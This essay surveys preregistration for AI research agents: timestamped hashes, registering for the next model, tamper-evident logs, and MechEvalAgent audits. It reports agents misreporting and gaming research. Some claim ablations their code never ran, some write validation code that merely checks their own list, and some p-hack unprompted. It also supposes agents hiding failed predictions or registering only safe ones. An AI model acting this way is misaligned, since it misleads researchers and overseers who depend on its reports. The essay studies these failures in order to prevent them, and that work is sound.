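A researcher can change an interpretability agent's prompt, temperature (how random its output is) or underlying model and run it again until it produces a claim that passes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists choices of this kind, including the model version, the tools the agent may use, the number of retries, how to handle refusals and which runs to leave out. The paper is about language models as participants in behavioural experiments, but most of the list also applies to agents that do research.

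To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull a later estimate towards it. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the truth, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gives 2,430 defensible versions. On an index where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed with each other and reported either a robust effect or none.

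Vaccaro's template therefore asks for the exact model version, all prompts word for word, the settings and the rules for invalid answers. Three of its other requirements are especially relevant to circuit research:

- Researchers must disclose the pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried before choosing these.
- If they plan to check a result on several models or prompts, they must list all of them in advance and report all of them afterwards.
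- They may adapt the study to early results, but only by rules written beforehand. For example, a rule might say that if the unmodified model gets fewer than 90% of the prompts right, the researchers will switch to the next set of templates on a list.

Without disclosure of pilot work, a researcher could explore widely and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can still lie about the pilot work.

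### Confirming a result on the next model

Another way to close this loophole is to run the final test on a model that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for studies that use a language model to label data. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.) The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with criteria for eligible future models, and then runs the analysis on the first newly released model that qualifies. The criteria must be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new model meets them.

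Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find, each with 100 items. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories, which should be the second day half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labeled at least 3% of the reviews AI-generated or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

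| Task | Successful hacks | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

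These percentages should be compared with a baseline, because the threshold for a hack was low. With 100 diaries, coin tosses would pick the second day at least 53 times in nearly a third of attempts. In the published diary results, about 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration met the threshold. After a hack, 27% met it again on the next model, so tuning gave the researcher almost no lasting advantage. For the reviews, the figures were about 12% and 26%, so some of the advantage carried over. The protocol makes a hack much less likely to succeed, but how many false positives remain depends on how strict the test is.

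The median wait between releases was only about ten days. It would be longer for circuit research, because researchers can patch activations only in models whose weights they can access. The claim would also have to cover future models, as "models of this size solve the task by detecting the repeated name" does. The method could also help when a language model grades the agent's explanations, because the agent can't tune its wording to a grader that nobody has released yet.

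### Proving when someone wrote the plan

A preregistration is useful only if readers can check that it came before the results. To show this, researchers often use a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so a researcher can publish the hash before getting results and release the file later.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that a hash proves a document hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not when it was hashed. The dates in a code repository don't prove this either, because they come from the author's own computer. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a program that recomputes the hash of the registered plan with every change to the code. This prevents accidental edits but doesn't prove when the plan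 was registered.

The weakness is greatest when the whole record stays private. *LuthorSQL* (2026) describes a model that writes database queries. Its registrations were private files timestamped by the developers' own repository. Two registrations entered the repository together with their results, so the record can't show which came first. In several other cases, the registration and its result are only three to nine minutes apart. The developers disclose all this and say they will use an external registry in future.

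Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, also relied on hashes and times in their own repository for the first of their four studies, which tested the prompts and settings around small language models. Readers have to trust those times. They registered their fourth plan with an outside registry, the Open Science Framework, but forgot to record the hashes of the exact requests before the first call to the replication data. They noticed this after they knew the results, and downgraded every result of that study from confirmatory to descriptive.

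Another weakness of a private hash is that it hides the prediction's content. An agent could separately hash two predictions, "the heads pass on the name" and "the heads pass on the position", then reveal only the one that turned out to be right. The reader would see a valid hash with a correct date and would not know about the other one.

Third-party timestamps can show that a plan existed before an experiment began. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) registered the hash of its plan with a timestamping service and with three calendars of OpenTimestamps, which anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. The study drew the random numbers that assigned its experimental conditions after this, and any reader can verify the order. The published plan still says that the study has no results, because correcting this outdated statement would have changed the hash.

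A good record also discloses what the researchers already knew when they froze their plan. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the date on which the researchers froze each part of the plan and lists their earlier contact with the data. They fixed one decision rule as a formula before any of the compressed models existed.

### Many copies and late registrations

Human researchers rarely run a study in secret and then register it, because a study usually takes months. An interpretability agent can patch 200 pairs in seconds, hide the results if they are bad, and register the claim if they are good. A developer can also have 20 copies of the agent each register a different claim. Every registration is then genuine, but by the earlier calculation there is about a 76% chance that at least one false claim passes. Both problems can arise even when the developer is honest. Thomas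 and colleagues cite research in which automated research systems frequently p-hacked without anyone telling them to.

Existing registries offer some protection against multiple registrations. As Thomas and colleagues note, the registry AsPredicted blocks submissions that are nearly identical, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a set period. Blocking near-copies will probably work less well against agents, since a language model can easily reword a plan. It is more reliable to count tests than documents, and for that a program outside the agent's control has to run them:

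1. The agent submits its registration. The program gives it a number and has an outside service timestamp its hash.
2. Only then does the program draw a random seed and generate the 200 pairs.
3. The program runs the registered predictions against the interventions and writes the result to a log that the agent can't edit.
4. The developer publishes the whole log, including failures, crashes and claims that the agent withdrew.

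The agent can't run this test before it registers its claim, because the pairs are generated only afterward. It can still try the claim on other pairs from the same generator, but that is ordinary use of the discovery set and gives it no unfair advantage. If nobody can generate new data, as with saved checkpoints of a model, the program has to control and record every access to the data instead.

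Each entry in the log can include the hash of the previous entry. Anyone who deleted or changed an entry would then have to recompute the hashes in all the later entries, and an outsider who had saved a recent hash would notice the difference.

A complete log lets readers set the right pass mark. Suppose 20 copies of an agent each test a different false claim, but the developer reports only five of the tests. The Bonferroni correction for five claims gives a pass mark of 156 out of 200. The chance that at least one of the 20 claims reaches that mark is about 14%, rather than the intended 5%. Correcting for all 20 claims raises the mark to 159. The count should include every registered claim that was a candidate for the final report, even if another copy proposed it. No log can include unpublished attempts by another organisation that studied the same circuit.

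### Checking the code against the plan

Even with a perfect log, the code may not do what the plan says. Before their four studies, Xu and Chen had an automated search that found a setting that improved a model's score, and the gain appeared again on a second set of data. A later audit found that the program had been sending the model the correct answer to each question as part of the conversation. The second test did not reveal this because it used the same program. In their first two studies, Xu and Chen deliberately inserted several kinds of errors, and repeating the test with the same program confirmed the distorted result in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate.

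Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that looks for such problems in interpretability research. MechEvalAgent receives the plan, the code, the data and the final report, and works through a checklist in three parts:

- Coherence: does the code follow the plan, and do the results support the conclusions?
- Reproducibility: does the code run, and does a fresh run without access to the report give the same results?
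- Generalisability: do the findings hold for new data or another model?

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. Ten were attempts by an AI agent to replicate a published result, ten were an agent's work on an open question, such as which circuit detects sarcasm, and ten were by human researchers. MechEvalAgent found at least one reproducibility failure in 93% of the projects and at least one coherence failure in 80%. Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 others.

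Some of the failures are the kind that preregistration is meant to prevent. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on an early version of the system, Tan (2025) describes agents that claimed to have run ablations although their code contained none. In one project on a task like IOI, the code that supposedly validated a circuit only checked whether each component was on the agent's own list, but a reader of the report would have seen a successful validation.

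When Bai and colleagues let the evaluator read the code but not run it, or removed its access to the code entirely, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45% on average. They also had to stop the evaluator from changing the files it was evaluating, so they restricted its access and tracked every change.

The evaluator still missed 20 of the 87 failures. The 51 additional failures are less certain because a project failed an item if any of three runs failed it, which catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The human reviewers rated the quality of the evaluations at about 4.7 out of 5, but they were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each project. As Tan said in the talk, nobody yet knows how to evaluate this kind of evaluator. Until someone does, researchers should treat its report as a list of possible problems to check.

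### Does preregistration stifle exploration?

Many discoveries start with a surprise, and critics worry that a fixed plan discourages researchers from following it up. Vaccaro replies that researchers who preregister can still explore, as long as they report a surprising result as exploratory and then register a new test of it. This adds little work for an interpretability agent, which can explore the discovery set as freely as before, change its claim a hundred times and register only the last version. A new test then takes minutes if the researcher can generate new prompts.

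Rerunning a published experiment doesn't reveal the prompts, metrics and claims that its authors tried and dropped, and low costs make it easier to try more of them. Registration can therefore still help, although Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt that it has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can run it again.

Strict plans have drawbacks. Xu and Chen gave up the confirmatory status of a whole study because a set of hashes was missing, although the omission didn't change any of the numbers. Researchers may also realise halfway through a study that a different metric would have been better. Vaccaro accepts such changes if the researchers disclose and justify them, and they can report both analyses.

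A more serious risk is that agents might explore freely but register only safe predictions. If a developer rewards an agent for confirmed predictions, the agent will learn to predict results that are almost certain, such as that ablating an important head will change the output. HYVE's weaker validation plans already resembled such predictions. The developer should reward the agent for predicting results that conflict with a rival claim, or that a reader who didn't know the agent's claim would get wrong, and should count an informative failure as a useful result.
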